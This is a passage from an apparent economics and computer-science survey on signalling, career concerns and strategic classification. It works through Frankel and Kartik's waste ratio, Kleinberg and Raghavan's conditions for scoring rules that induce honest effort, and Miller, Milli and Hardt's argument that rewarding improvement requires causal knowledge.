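In the first row, schooling teaches nothing, so its whole cost is wasted. In the second, high-productivity workers would take 2 units for the learning alone, but low-productivity workers would gain by copying them. The high group therefore takes another 0.41 units. These cost only 0.04 more than they add to output, because just above 2 units, a little more schooling adds almost as much to output as it costs. In the third row, the high group wants so much schooling for the learning alone that the low group wouldn't gain by copying it, so employers can tell the groups apart at no extra cost. Spence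 worried that very productive schooling might stop working as a signal, which would happen if there were a maximum that both groups reached.

Productive schooling also changes who gains when employers cannot tell workers apart. In the basic model, low-productivity workers gain from being mistaken for high-productivity ones. *The More Abstract the Better?*, a paper on educational signalling, notes that this may no longer hold when education is productive, because blending in requires more schooling than they want. In the second row of the table, suppose 40 per cent of workers are in the high group and everyone takes 2 units. Employers pay everyone the average output of 3.4, but the schooling costs a low-productivity worker 2, leaving 1.4. The same worker would have 1.5 after taking one unit and being recognised as low-productivity.

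In these examples, signalling never leads people to take too little schooling. Thompson and Thompson (1975), in *On the Efficiency of a Competitive Equilibrium*, dispute the general conclusion that people take too much. They point out that a student who stays in school may do badly and so lower employers' opinion of their ability. This is a good objection where employers learn mainly from grades. If employers learn nothing about a student from enrolment alone, good and bad results should balance out on average, and the typical student does not improve their reputation by enrolling. The objection is weaker where employers look mainly at whether someone has a degree.

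### Career concerns

In Spence's model, workers know how productive they are. Bengt Holmström modelled managers who know no more about their own ability than employers do, and who work hard to influence what employers conclude about it. Economists call this motive *career concerns*. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) sets out the model and corrects some of its mathematics.

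Each year a manager's output is ability plus effort plus luck. Employers see output but not its three parts. At the start of each year they pay a wage equal to the output they expect, so effort that year can raise only later wages.

Suppose a manager has a two-year career, and effort of *a* costs the manager *a*²/2. If ability and luck vary equally, employers credit half of any surprise in output to ability, so an extra unit of output in the first year raises the second year's wage by half a unit. The manager therefore increases effort until its marginal cost, *a*, equals 0.5. Employers can work this out, so they subtract 0.5 from output before judging ability, and on average they judge it correctly.

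The manager has to make the effort even though it doesn't mislead employers. A manager who did nothing would save 0.125 in effort, but output would be 0.5 lower than employers expected. They would attribute half of the shortfall to low ability and cut next year's wage by 0.25.

Career concerns can produce too much effort as well as too little. In the model, a unit of effort adds one unit of output, so the efficient effort is 1 every year. In a four-year career without discounting, managers choose efforts of about 1.08, 0.58, 0.25 and 0. They overwork in the first year because good output raises three later wages and because employers, who know little about them, react strongly to it. They make no effort in the last year because there are no later wages to raise. Heinsalu found that one of Holmström's equations began a year too early, counting effort as if it could raise a wage already paid,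 but the correction leaves the results qualitatively the same.

If a manager's ability keeps changing, employers never finish learning about it, so effort need not fade. In a career with no fixed end, effort settles at a constant level. That level is about 0.82 if employers credit half of each surprise to ability and managers value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's.

In this model the evaluator gets useful effort without losing any information, because all managers face the same incentives and costs, so none is better at gaming than another. If some managers responded more strongly than others, the evaluator would again have to trade off effort against accuracy.

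### How much of the benefit does signalling use up?

Frankel and Kartik's later paper, *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), measures the cost of signalling when agents differ only in quality and their signals reveal it fully. Their *waste ratio* is the cost of an agent's signal divided by what the agent gains from being recognised, compared with being taken for the lowest type. Under their main assumptions it is the same for everyone:

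waste ratio = *B*/(*B* + *S*).

*B* is the percentage by which the reward rises when an agent's perceived quality rises by 1 per cent. *S* is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when true quality rises by 1 per cent. Waste is high when rewards climb steeply with quality, and low when better agents find signalling much easier.

In the textbook case, the reward equals perceived quality θ and a signal of *a* costs *a*/θ, so *B* and *S* are both 1. The signal must rise by θ for each unit of quality to keep agents from imitating those just above them, so an agent of quality θ sends a signal of θ²/2. This signal costs θ/2, half the reward.

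Making the signal harder for everyone does not change this ratio. If each point on a test takes twice as much work, applicants aim for fewer points and put in the same total effort. Doubling the reward doubles both effort and benefits, so the ratio again stays the same, although total waste doubles. Frankel and Kartik conclude that making college admission tests uniformly easier or harder may not reduce waste. A test on which able students had a larger relative advantage would help, because it would raise *S*. They acknowledge that the result may not hold if students also differ in test-taking skill, as in the muddled-information model.

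In general, more candidates or fewer prizes mean more waste, and with similar candidates and a fixed number of prizes, waste approaches 100 per cent as the field grows. Suppose *N* candidates compete for one prize, which goes to the one who appears best. If quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a candidate of quality θ beats all the others with probability θ^(*N* − 1), so *B* is *N* − 1. When *S* is 1, the waste ratio is (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 50 per cent with two candidates and 90 per cent with ten. Frankel and Kartik featured this formula in the January 2026 abstract, but in the September version it is a special case. With ten candidates and an *S* of 4, the ratio is 9/13, or about 69 per cent.

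Even a large waste can be worthwhile if the information is valuable enough. Frankel and Kartik consider employers who invest more in workers they believe to be better. When *B* is 2, full signalling beats no signalling if the standard deviation of quality, divided by its average, is above √(2/*S*). This threshold is 1 when *S* is 2, so workers must differ a great deal, but it falls to 0.5 when *S* is 8.

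All of these figures count the cost of signalling as a pure loss, which remains a common assumption. In *Signaling Design* (2025), the ideal outcome involves no effort because education is unproductive. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) likewise assumes that better signals have no direct productive benefit. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that education builds skills, and say that a full accounting must weigh such benefits against the waste.

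Their formula can be extended to signalling that produces some benefit. If half of what agents spend on signalling comes back as a benefit to other people, agents behave as before and the net waste halves. With ten candidates, it falls from 90 per cent to 45 per cent. But if agents themselves recover half of what they spend, signalling becomes half as expensive for everyone, and the waste ratio does not depend on that expense. Competition leads agents to spend twice as much, which uses up the whole private benefit and leaves their net loss at 90 per cent. The schooling example turned out better because the first units of schooling were worth more than they cost, so students wanted some anyway.

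### Do evaluators value the trait only because their test rewards it?

An evaluator can defend almost any gameable test by saying that the ability to game it is valuable. Frankel and Kartik say only that the ability to study for a test could be correlated with better performance in later classes, and they offer no evidence that it is. In their model, gaming ability also includes having money for tutors and being willing to cheat, so a university that raises κ because it values diligence will reward those as well.

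The model allows a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose a university believes that κ is 0.5 when it is really 0, but still gets the average decision right. With *m* at 1, it chooses a weight of 0.630 instead of 0.590, and its true loss rises only from 0.289 to 0.294. Its larger error is to believe that its decisions miss about 5 per cent of the variation in what it cares about, when they really miss 29 per cent. The choice of weight matters more when the test is much easier to manipulate. With *m* at 10, the same mistake raises the loss from 0.77 to 0.89, and ignoring the test altogether would give a loss of 1.

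The objection is therefore most serious for tests that are easy to game, but a university can check whether it applies. It could compare students who got the same score when nothing depended on it, and see whether those whose scores rose most when the test counted did better at university. It would have to judge their performance on tasks where test tricks do not help, such as laboratory work or a dissertation. If it used multiple-choice exams in the same format, gaming ability would predict success whether or not it had any other value.

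## Which kinds of effort can a scoring rule induce?

In the models so far, an agent responds to a rule by doing more or less of one thing. But students usually have several ways to raise a grade, and their teachers care which ones they choose. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a scoring rule can steer people towards the activities the evaluator wants. Their evaluator cares only about how people use their effort, not about finding out who is able.

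### Effort, features and scores

The agent has a fixed budget of effort, *B*, to divide among *m* activities. An *effort profile* (*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ) lists how much goes to each. The evaluator never sees the profile. If it did, it could simply reward the activities it wanted. It sees only *n* features, and feature *i* has the value

*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(α₁ᵢ*x*₁ + α₂ᵢ*x*₂ + … + αₘᵢ*x*ₘ).

Each entry αⱼᵢ of the *effort matrix* is the amount that one unit of activity *j* contributes to feature *i*. The function *f*ᵢ converts the total contribution into the feature the evaluator sees. It always rises with effort but may be concave, so that the tenth hour of work adds less to a grade than the first.

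The evaluator publishes a rule that turns the features into a score, and the agent chooses the profile with the highest score. The rule must be *monotone*, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score and raising every feature always increases it. The simplest monotone rules are *linear*, where the score is a weighted sum of the features with no negative weights.

The evaluator decides which activities count as good. It usually wants improvement rather than gaming, but it can also prefer some kinds of improvement to others. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who would rather patients reduce their risk of heart disease through diet than through statins, although both work. Unwanted responses are not always gaming, either. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's worry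 that families could avoid asking for help if child-welfare risk scores count their past use of public services.

### Studying against cheating

Suppose a course has a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each grade. An hour spent on cheating in the test adds 3 points to the test grade, and an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 points to the homework grade. A student with ten hours has these options, among others:

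| Use of ten hours | Test grade | Homework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 20 | 20 |
| Cheating on the test | 30 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 30 |
| Five hours of each kind of cheating | 15 | 15 |

Cheating is the quickest way to raise either grade, so a teacher who counted only one grade would encourage students to cheat. But studying raises both grades at once. To raise them as much as one hour of studying does, a student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating on the test and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in all.

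Now let the test have weight *w* in the final grade and homework have weight 1 − *w*. An hour of studying adds 2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 points, whatever *w* is. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3*w*, which is no more than 2 if *w* is at most 2/3. An hour of copying adds 3(1 − *w*), which is no more than 2 if *w* is at least 1/3. The student will therefore spend all ten hours studying if *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the student is indifferent, but the rule still induces studying under Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition, which requires only that no other effort profile does better.

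If studying adds only 1 point per hour to each grade, the teacher can't induce it. A student can replace an hour of studying with 1/3 of an hour of each kind of cheating, or 2/3 of an hour in total. Ten hours of studying give grades of 10 and 10, while five hours of each kind of cheating still give 15 and 15. Every monotone rule gives a higher score when both grades are higher, so neither different weights nor a more elaborate monotone rule will help.

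The same reasoning applies to a restaurant on a review site. The restaurant can pay people to write good reviews or to check in at its address, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that the site balance reviews and check-ins when it ranks restaurants.

### Substitutability

To extend the test to any number of activities and features, Kleinberg and Raghavan define the *substitutability* of an activity *j* as the least effort that matches or beats, on every feature, one unit of *j*. It is the solution κⱼ of a linear programme:

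minimise *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₘ

subject to α₁ᵢ*y*₁ + α₂ᵢ*y*₂ + … + αₘᵢ*y*ₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature *i*, with no *y* below zero.

The *y*s are the amounts of effort in each activity that together replace one unit of *j*. The agent can always keep doing that unit of *j*, so κⱼ is never above 1. If κⱼ is below 1, the agent can get the same features with less effort. In the classroom example, the substitutability of studying is 1 when a unit of studying adds 2 points to each grade, and 2/3 when it adds 1 point.

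If κⱼ is below 1, an agent facing a monotone rule never chooses the activity. Suppose an agent did spend *x*ⱼ hours on it. The agent could drop those hours and follow the recipe instead, which takes only κⱼ*x*ⱼ hours and leaves every feature at least as high as before. That frees (1 − κⱼ)*x*ⱼ hours, which the agent can use to raise every feature, and so the score. The original profile was therefore not the best one. (This assumes that some activity affects each feature.)

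The other direction is harder. We have to show that if κⱼ is 1, some weights make the activity worth choosing. We start with the case without diminishing returns, and look for weights that make a unit of *j* worth as many points as possible while no activity is worth more than 1 point per unit. This linear programme is the *dual* of the one above, and by a standard theorem the two have the same solution value. So if the least effort that can replace a unit of *j* is 1 unit, there are weights at which *j* earns 1 point per unit and no activity earns more. An agent facing these weights can maximise its score by spending the whole budget on *j*.

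In the classroom example, weights of 1/4 on each grade make an hour of studying worth 1 point and an hour of cheating worth 0.75. When studying adds only 1 point to each grade, the best weights are 1/3 each. An hour of cheating is then worth 1 point and an hour of studying only 2/3, which matches the 2/3 we found by looking for the replacement that takes the least effort.

Diminishing returns don't affect whether a scoring rule can induce a given effort profile. At that profile, extra effort raises some features more slowly than others, but these slopes multiply both sides of each constraint in the replacement programme, so they cancel out. The evaluator does have to adjust the weights to make up for them. Suppose that, after ten hours of studying, the test grade responds to extra effort only a quarter as strongly as the homework grade. With equal weights, the next hour of studying is worth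 1.25 points and the next hour of copying 1.5, so the student will do some copying. For the student to spend all their time studying, the teacher has to give the test between 2/3 and 8/9 of the total weight.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem is that if any monotone rule induces a given profile, whatever its mix of activities, then some linear rule does too. Linear rules can also induce every other way of dividing the budget among the same activities. An algorithm can find the weights in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. A teacher whose students all have the same options therefore gains nothing from nonlinear schemes such as counting only the lower of the two grades.

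An activity that raises no feature has a substitutability of zero, because doing nothing produces the same feature values. So no scoring rule can induce teachers to cover statistics if the test leaves it out and no other feature shows whether they taught it.

### Inducing several activities at once

An evaluator that can induce each of two activities separately may be unable to induce both together. Suppose a school gives grades in French and Spanish. An hour of practice in either language adds 3 points to that language's grade, and an hour spent learning to hide a translation app in exams adds 2 points to both grades. If the school counts only one language, students practise that language. But an hour split evenly between the two languages adds 1.5 points to each grade, and 45 minutes spent learning to hide the app adds just as much, so no monotone rule will get a student to practise both.

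The condition for inducing a set of activities is similar to the one for a single activity. An evaluator can induce the set unless agents can match some mix of its activities on every feature with less total effort. If an evaluator can induce a set, it can also induce any smaller set within it. If the evaluator only wants agents to avoid unwanted activities, it is enough for one wanted activity to have a substitutability of 1.

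But an evaluator will usually care about the mix. Kleinberg and Raghavan let it have any concave objective, such as one that rewards variety, and ask how hard it is to find the best inducible profile. The problem is easy in two cases. If all the wanted activities are jointly inducible, every way of dividing effort among them is available, so the evaluator can pick the best and then find weights for it. If there are only a few wanted activities, it can check every subset. Three activities have only seven non-empty subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, and the general problem is NP-hard. To prove this, Kleinberg and Raghavan build cases like the language school with many subjects, in which certain pairs clash because a shortcut undercuts them. Finding the largest set of activities the evaluator can induce then means finding the largest set with no clashing pair, a well-known hard problem.

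The set of suitable rules can also be *non-convex*, meaning that an average of two suitable rules may be unsuitable. At the language school, students practise French if its weight is at least 2/3, practise Spanish if French has a weight of at most 1/3, and otherwise use the app. The average of a French-only rule and a Spanish-only rule therefore leads them to cheat by using the app. When effort has diminishing returns, even the rules that induce the same two activities can form a non-convex set. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, one rule leads the agent to divide effort 1/3 to 2/3 between two wanted activities, and another reverses the split. The average of the two rules leads the agent to put some effort into an unwanted activity.

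These gaps make it hard to find the most accurate rule among those with good incentives. The problem is easier when the evaluator wants only one activity, because the suitable weights then form a single block. Suppose our teacher finds that a weight of 0.8 on the test best predicts what past students remembered a year later. At that weight, cheating on the test would earn 2.4 points an hour and studying only 2. If the teacher wants students to study, the best weight is 2/3, even though it fits the old data less well.

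### Holmström and Milgrom on measured and unmeasured work

Economists had already studied a related problem in employment. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills.

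In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees noisy measures of some of them and pays a wage that rises linearly with each measure. Because the agent dislikes risk, the employer has to compensate the agent for the uncertainty created by a strong incentive based on a noisy measure. Unlike Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents, the agent here also does some of each task without extra pay.

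Suppose a teacher teaches tested skills and untested skills. A little more of each is worth *v*₁ and *v*₂ to the school. Let *k* measure how far the two compete for the teacher's energy. It is positive if doing more of one makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier. If the cost of each task rises at the same unit rate, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per point becomes

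bonus = (*v*₁ − *kv*₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²)),

where *r* is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in test scores. The noisy column below sets *r*σ² to 1.

| Tasks | Value of untested skills (*v*₁ = 1) | Best bonus, exact test | Best bonus, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Independent (*k* = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compete (*k* = 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
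| Compete (*k* = 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the school should pay no bonus even though the test measures basic skills perfectly and the school values them. Any bonus would draw too much effort away from the untested skills.

Holmström and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best for an agent who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care or courtesy, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. The builder is willing to put in some hours without a bonus and doesn't mind which tasks they go to. If the owner offers even a small bonus for speed, the builder puts every hour into speed. Holmström and Milgrom think this may be why home remodelling contracts so seldom include bonuses for finishing on time.

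The strength of incentives matters in Holmström and Milgrom's model, whereas only the relative weights matter in Kleinberg and Raghavan's. Doubling every weight in the classroom example changes nothing, because the student uses all ten hours anyway. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is therefore more useful for deciding how to divide marks between pieces of coursework, and Holmström and Milgrom's for deciding whether marks or pay should depend on measured results at all. Like Frankel and Kartik, who argue for flattening, Holmström and Milgrom see a reason to weaken incentives when the measure can be manipulated. They note that an employer may need to do so because agents waste resources on manipulation, and that this can lead to exactly the same bonus as noise in the measure would.

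An employer can also restrict the activities that compete with the wanted one, as a teacher does by having a test invigilated. In the case where studying adds only 1 point to each grade, no rule can induce it. But if invigilators cut the return to cheating on the test from 3 points an hour to 1, a student needs 1 + 1/3 hours of cheating and copying to match an hour of studying, so a rule can induce studying again. The teacher doesn't have to stop students copying homework, as long as the test has a weight of at least 2/3.

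### Hermalin and Katz's condition

The earlier result closest to substitutability comes from *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991). An agent picks one action, which leads to a random outcome, and an employer pays according to the outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) states that the employer can induce an action unless some mix of other actions gives every outcome the same probability as that action does, at a lower average cost to the agent.

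Suppose a salesperson can coast, which costs 1 and always leads to low sales, or push hard, which costs 4 and always leads to high sales. The employer wants a third approach, careful preparation, which costs 3 and leads to high sales half the time. Tossing a coin to choose between coasting and pushing gives the same chance of high sales at an average cost of 2.5. So whatever the employer pays for high and low sales, the average payoff from coasting and pushing is 0.5 higher than the payoff from preparing. At least one of them is therefore better than preparing, and no contract can induce preparation.

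Hermalin and Katz require the replacement to match the original outcomes exactly, while Kleinberg and Raghavan require it only to match or beat them. The requirements differ because Kleinberg and Raghavan's rules are monotone, meaning that a better outcome never lowers the score. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows that if pay may never fall as results improve, an employer can't induce an action when some mix of other actions takes less effort and is at least as likely to reach any given level of results.

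Kleinberg and Raghavan say that these earlier models cannot express their own, in which agents divide effort among many activities and produce several features at once. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, found a closer connection. With one agent, a linear rule and no diminishing returns, we can rescale the points that an activity adds to each feature and read them as probabilities of different outcomes. The agent then faces the same problem in both models. The evaluator's problem still differs, because an employer wants to keep wages down, while a teacher loses nothing by giving high marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan mainly add the treatment of diminishing returns and the proof that more complicated rules don't help with a single agent.

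### If the evaluator misjudges the options

Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator knows the whole effort matrix. A real teacher has to guess how well cheating works, and a small mistake can have a large effect. Suppose the teacher gives the test a weight of 0.6, believing that cheating on it adds 3 points an hour. If cheating really adds 3.5, an hour of cheating is worth 2.1 points to the student and an hour of studying is worth 2, so the student spends all ten hours cheating. With equal weights, the student would still study unless cheating added more than 4 points an hour. A teacher who is unsure should therefore stay near the middle of the suitable range of weights.

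Dütting and colleagues credit Gabriel Carroll with a more general result from economics about unknown options. Suppose an employer knows that a worker could take an action that produces 100 and costs the worker 16, but doesn't know the worker's other options. If the employer pays the worker 40 per cent of output, the worker can get 40 − 16 = 24 from the known action. The worker will choose another action only if the payment for it is at least 24, which means output of at least 60 and at least 36 for the employer. Carroll proved that no other contract guarantees the employer more.

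This contract pays a share of what the employer values, but a teacher can't award a share of a student's learning, because only the grades are visible. Alon and colleagues warn that a "linear contract" in this sense is different from a linear scoring rule. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* (2021) studies scoring rules and finds that simple linear ones have the best worst-case results when the evaluator is uncertain how people can manipulate their features. An evaluator can also learn from how people respond, as in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020), which assumes no prior knowledge of the available actions.

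### If students have different options

If students differ only in how many hours they have, and returns don't diminish, the same weights work for all of them. Finding such weights is harder if students differ in what an hour achieves. Alon and colleagues extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to this case, requiring the evaluator to use one rule for everyone, as a teacher normally must.

In their example, which we can give to two students called Fay and Gus, each has one unit of effort. Studying adds 4 to Fay's test grade and *p* to her homework grade, and she can cheat only on homework, which adds 9. Gus is her mirror image. Studying adds *p* to his test grade and 4 to his homework grade, and he can cheat only on the test, which adds 9. A teacher with only Fay in the class could count just the test, and a teacher with only Gus could count just the homework. With both in the class, the answer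 depends on *p*:

| *p* | Linear rule | Count only the lower grade |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Works with equal weights | Works |
| 4 | Never works | Works |
| 1 | Never works | Fails, like every other monotone rule |

When *p* is 6 and each grade counts fully, studying is worth 10 and cheating 9. When *p* is 4, Fay will study only if the test's weight is at least 5/4 of the homework's, and Gus only if the homework's weight is at least 5/4 of the test's, so no choice of weights gets both to study. Counting only the lower grade does, because cheating raises only the grade that is already higher.

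When *p* is 1, Fay gets grades of 4 and 1 by studying. If she spends half her effort on cheating, she gets 2 and 5, which are both higher than the 1 and 4 that Gus gets by studying. To keep her from cheating, the rule must therefore score her honest grades above his. But Gus can also beat Fay's honest grades by cheating, so the rule must score his honest grades above hers too, which is impossible. Working through the same inequalities for other values of *p* shows that linear rules work when *p* is at least 5, only nonlinear rules work when it is between 4 and 5, and no rule works when it is below 4.

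Alon and colleagues generalise this argument to any number of students. It can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one student to another if the first could use some unwanted effort to match or beat the second's honest results on every feature. To induce honest work, a rule must give each student's honest work at least as high a score as that of anyone they can imitate, and a strictly higher score if they can beat that person on every feature. A suitable monotone rule exists unless the arrows form a loop that would require a student to score more than themselves. With one type of student, linear rules are as good as any others. With many types, Alon and colleagues construct cases with any number of students in which a nonlinear rule induces all of them to work honestly and no linear rule induces more than one to do so.

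Linear rules do have the advantage of being easier to compute:

| Evaluator's goal | Any monotone rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows one given profile | Easy | Easy |
| Everyone uses only wanted activities | Easy if the number of features is fixed | Easy if the number of features is fixed |
| As many people as possible do so | Hard even with two features | Easy if the number of features is fixed |

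"Easy" here means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means NP-complete. Courses usually have only a few graded components, so a teacher could find the linear rule that works for the most students. But Alon and colleagues assume that the teacher knows every student's effort matrix, which is an even stronger assumption than knowing one student's.

### If people respond imperfectly, or only need to pass

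Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that agents divide their effort perfectly and leave human biases to later work. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, reports that the vast majority of papers in the field also have agents choose their best response. A margin for error also helps when agents misjudge the returns to effort. With equal weights in the classroom, an hour of studying is worth 2 points and an hour of cheating 1.5, so students would have to overestimate the return to cheating by a third before they switched. With a weight of 0.6 on the test, overestimating it by just over a tenth would be enough.

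Kleinberg and Raghavan also left open what happens when the score is only a pass or a fail. Such a rule is not monotone in their sense, because many improvements leave the result unchanged. Efthymiou and colleagues model an agent who knows how far they are below the pass mark and looks for the least burdensome way to reach it. If every hour is equally burdensome, the agent uses only the activity that adds the most points per hour. A student who needs 12 more points under equal weights studies for six hours and then stops, while a student who has already passed does nothing. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the set of suitable rules is generally non-convex if the evaluator wants to encourage more than one activity.

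Efthymiou and colleagues also let each activity become more tiring the longer the agent does it, which changes the result more than the pass mark does. In one version of their model, the agent divides effort in proportion to each activity's return. In the classroom example with equal weights, the returns are 2 for studying and 1.5 for each kind of cheating, so studying gets only 40 per cent of the student's effort. Changing the weights doesn't raise that share, because an hour of studying is always worth 2 points and the returns to the two kinds of cheating always add up to 3. The teacher can raise it only by making studying more productive or cheating less productive.

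## Why does rewarding improvement require causal knowledge?

Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator already knows which activities are worth encouraging, but real employers often have to guess. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, cite evidence that rewarding punctuality does not make staff more productive, for example, even though it sounds plausible that it would. They argue that an evaluator is unlikely to reward improvement successfully without knowing something about what causes quality.

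The paper's main example is a software company that counts contributions to open-source projects, which are programs that outsiders can help write, when screening applicants for engineering jobs. Applicants find out and start contributing more. Whether this makes them better engineers depends on why contributions and skill went together before. Writing open-source code may build skill, or skilled people may be more likely to write it. A *causal graph* shows such relationships by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the arrow runs either from contributions to skill or from skill to contributions.

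The company may be unable to tell which from its records. Suppose it measures both quantities in standard deviations from the average, both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.5. Either of these accounts fits:

- Contributions build skill: skill = 0.5 × contributions + other influences.
- Contributions reflect skill: contributions = 0.5 × skill + other influences.

If the other influences have a variance of 0.75 in each case, the two accounts produce the same data. They differ only in what happens after an *intervention*, which replaces the equation for one variable with a value that someone chooses. If every applicant makes one more unit of contributions, skill rises by 0.5 under the first account but stays the same under the second, because contributions do not appear in the second account's equation for skill.

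A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to a particular person if they had acted differently. Suppose Hana has contributions of 1 and skill of 2. Under the first account, 0.5 of her skill comes from her contributions and 1.5 from other influences. If we keep those influences at 1.5 and raise her contributions to 3, her skill becomes 3. Under the second account, it would still be 2. The company sees Hana's contributions but not her skill, so it can only average over the other influences she might have.

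### Improvement as the effect of a rule

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule *f* brings about as

I(*f*) = average quality after people respond to *f* − average quality before.

They say that the rule encourages improvement if I(*f*) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. I(*f*) measures the rule's effect as one would measure a medicine's, by how much better off people are with it than they would have been without it.

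The definition uses an average, so it can hide harm to some people. If 60 applicants gain 2 points of skill and 40 lose 1 point, average improvement is 0.8. Miller and colleagues also give a version for people who start with the same features, which would reveal some of these differences. Neither version has a separate category for informative responses. Schooling in Spence's basic model sorts workers by productivity without changing it, so I(*f*) is zero and the definition counts the schooling as gaming.

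### A good rule that uses no causal feature

Miller and colleagues use an example to show that an evaluator has to do more than reward the features that cause quality and ignore the rest. Suppose that practice builds skill and skill leads to contributions. One unit of practice adds one unit of skill. The company scores applicants only on contributions, which have no effect on skill.

Applicants can change their practice by *a* and their contributions by *b*. The cost is

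½(1.25*a*² + 2*cab* + *b*²),

where *c* says how the two activities interact. If *c* is −0.5, practising makes it easier to contribute. The score rises by *b*, so the applicant chooses *a* and *b* to make *b* minus the cost as large as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 1.25*a* = 0.5*b* and *b* = 1 + 0.5*a*, so *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.25. Skill therefore rises by 0.5, although the company rewards nothing that causes skill.

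The result depends on *c*:

| Interaction (*c*) | Change in practice | Change in contributions | Improvement in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5: practice helps | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 0: no interaction | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.5: the two compete for time | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.5 |

The causal graph and the scoring rule are the same in all three rows, but in the last row applicants cut back on practice to make time for contributions, much as teachers neglect untested skills in Holmström and Milgrom's example. An evaluator therefore needs to know people's costs as well as the causal graph.

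Exam grades are also non-causal features, because a clerical error that raised a student's grade would not teach the student anything. But exams can still encourage learning, because learning is often the easiest way to get a better grade.

### What a good incentive reveals about causes

Miller and colleagues' main theorem shows that anyone who could always design good incentives could also work out which way causal arrows point. Imagine a procedure that takes data on any population, along with people's costs of changing their features, and either returns a rule that produces improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose we know which variables have a direct causal link but not the direction of each link. For any linked pair, such as contributions and skill, we can find the direction in three steps:

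1. Tell the procedure that skill is the quality to improve.
2. Set the costs so that people can change only their contributions.
3. Ask for a rule.

If contributions affect skill, some rule works and the procedure returns one. If skill affects contributions, the procedure reports failure, because changing contributions could affect skill only through a loop of arrows, which the theorem rules out. One request per link is therefore enough to find the direction of every arrow.

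The two accounts of Hana's skill produce the same data, so a procedure that uses only the data and the costs must give the same answer for both. But the correct procedure would return a rule under one account and report failure under the other.

The theorem assumes that if one variable causes another, some change to the first can raise the average of the second. This assumption can be false. For example, the size of a bet affects how much a gambler wins or loses, but if the odds are fair, no size of bet raises average winnings. The procedure would then return failure, and we would draw the causal arrow the wrong way.

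Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se". An evaluator can get causal knowledge from experiments or from expertise in the subject. It also needs far less of this knowledge than the imaginary procedure provides, since it has to improve only one kind of quality in one population. A teacher may find a good marking scheme by luck, but the theorem rules out a general method that finds good incentives from passive records alone.

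The same problem arises in models that start from people's costs. Several assume that an action costs more the more it raises quality, and that actions that don't raise quality are free. Miller and colleagues prove that building such a cost function from data would also reveal the direction of the causal arrows. For example, if we found that extra contributions were free, we could conclude that they do not build skill.

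Shrivastava and colleagues object that causal graphs and lists of improvable features require knowledge that evaluators often lack. Their own model uses neither, but it makes a strong causal assumption that features keep their link with outcomes when people change them. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work that treats true quality as a fixed function of a person's features. They call this "the strongest possible causal model".

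### Learning by trying out rules

An evaluator can also publish a rule and observe the results. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* gets around Miller and colleagues' result this way, treating each published rule as an experiment on the people it scores. The paper separates three aims an evaluator might have: to improve people's outcomes, to predict those outcomes accurately, and to learn the true effect of each feature.

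Its example is a car insurer that sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how carefully they drive. Only careful driving and the licence directly reduce accident costs, each by 1 point per unit. Customers can buy a car, which adds 2 units of care because they drive more carefully to protect it. They can also learn to ride a motorcycle, which gives them a licence but also a taste for thrills that takes away 2 units of care.

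| Feature rewarded | What customers do | Reduction in accident costs |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Buy a car and drive more carefully | 2 |
| Driving a minivan | Nothing that affects safety | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Learn to ride and drive less carefully | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The best feature to use depends on the aim. Rewarding car ownership improves safety the most, although owning a car has no direct effect on accidents. Minivans may help with prediction, because worried parents tend to drive them. The licence is the only visible feature that directly affects accidents, but rewarding it makes the roads more dangerous, so rewarding a causal feature does not guarantee improvement.

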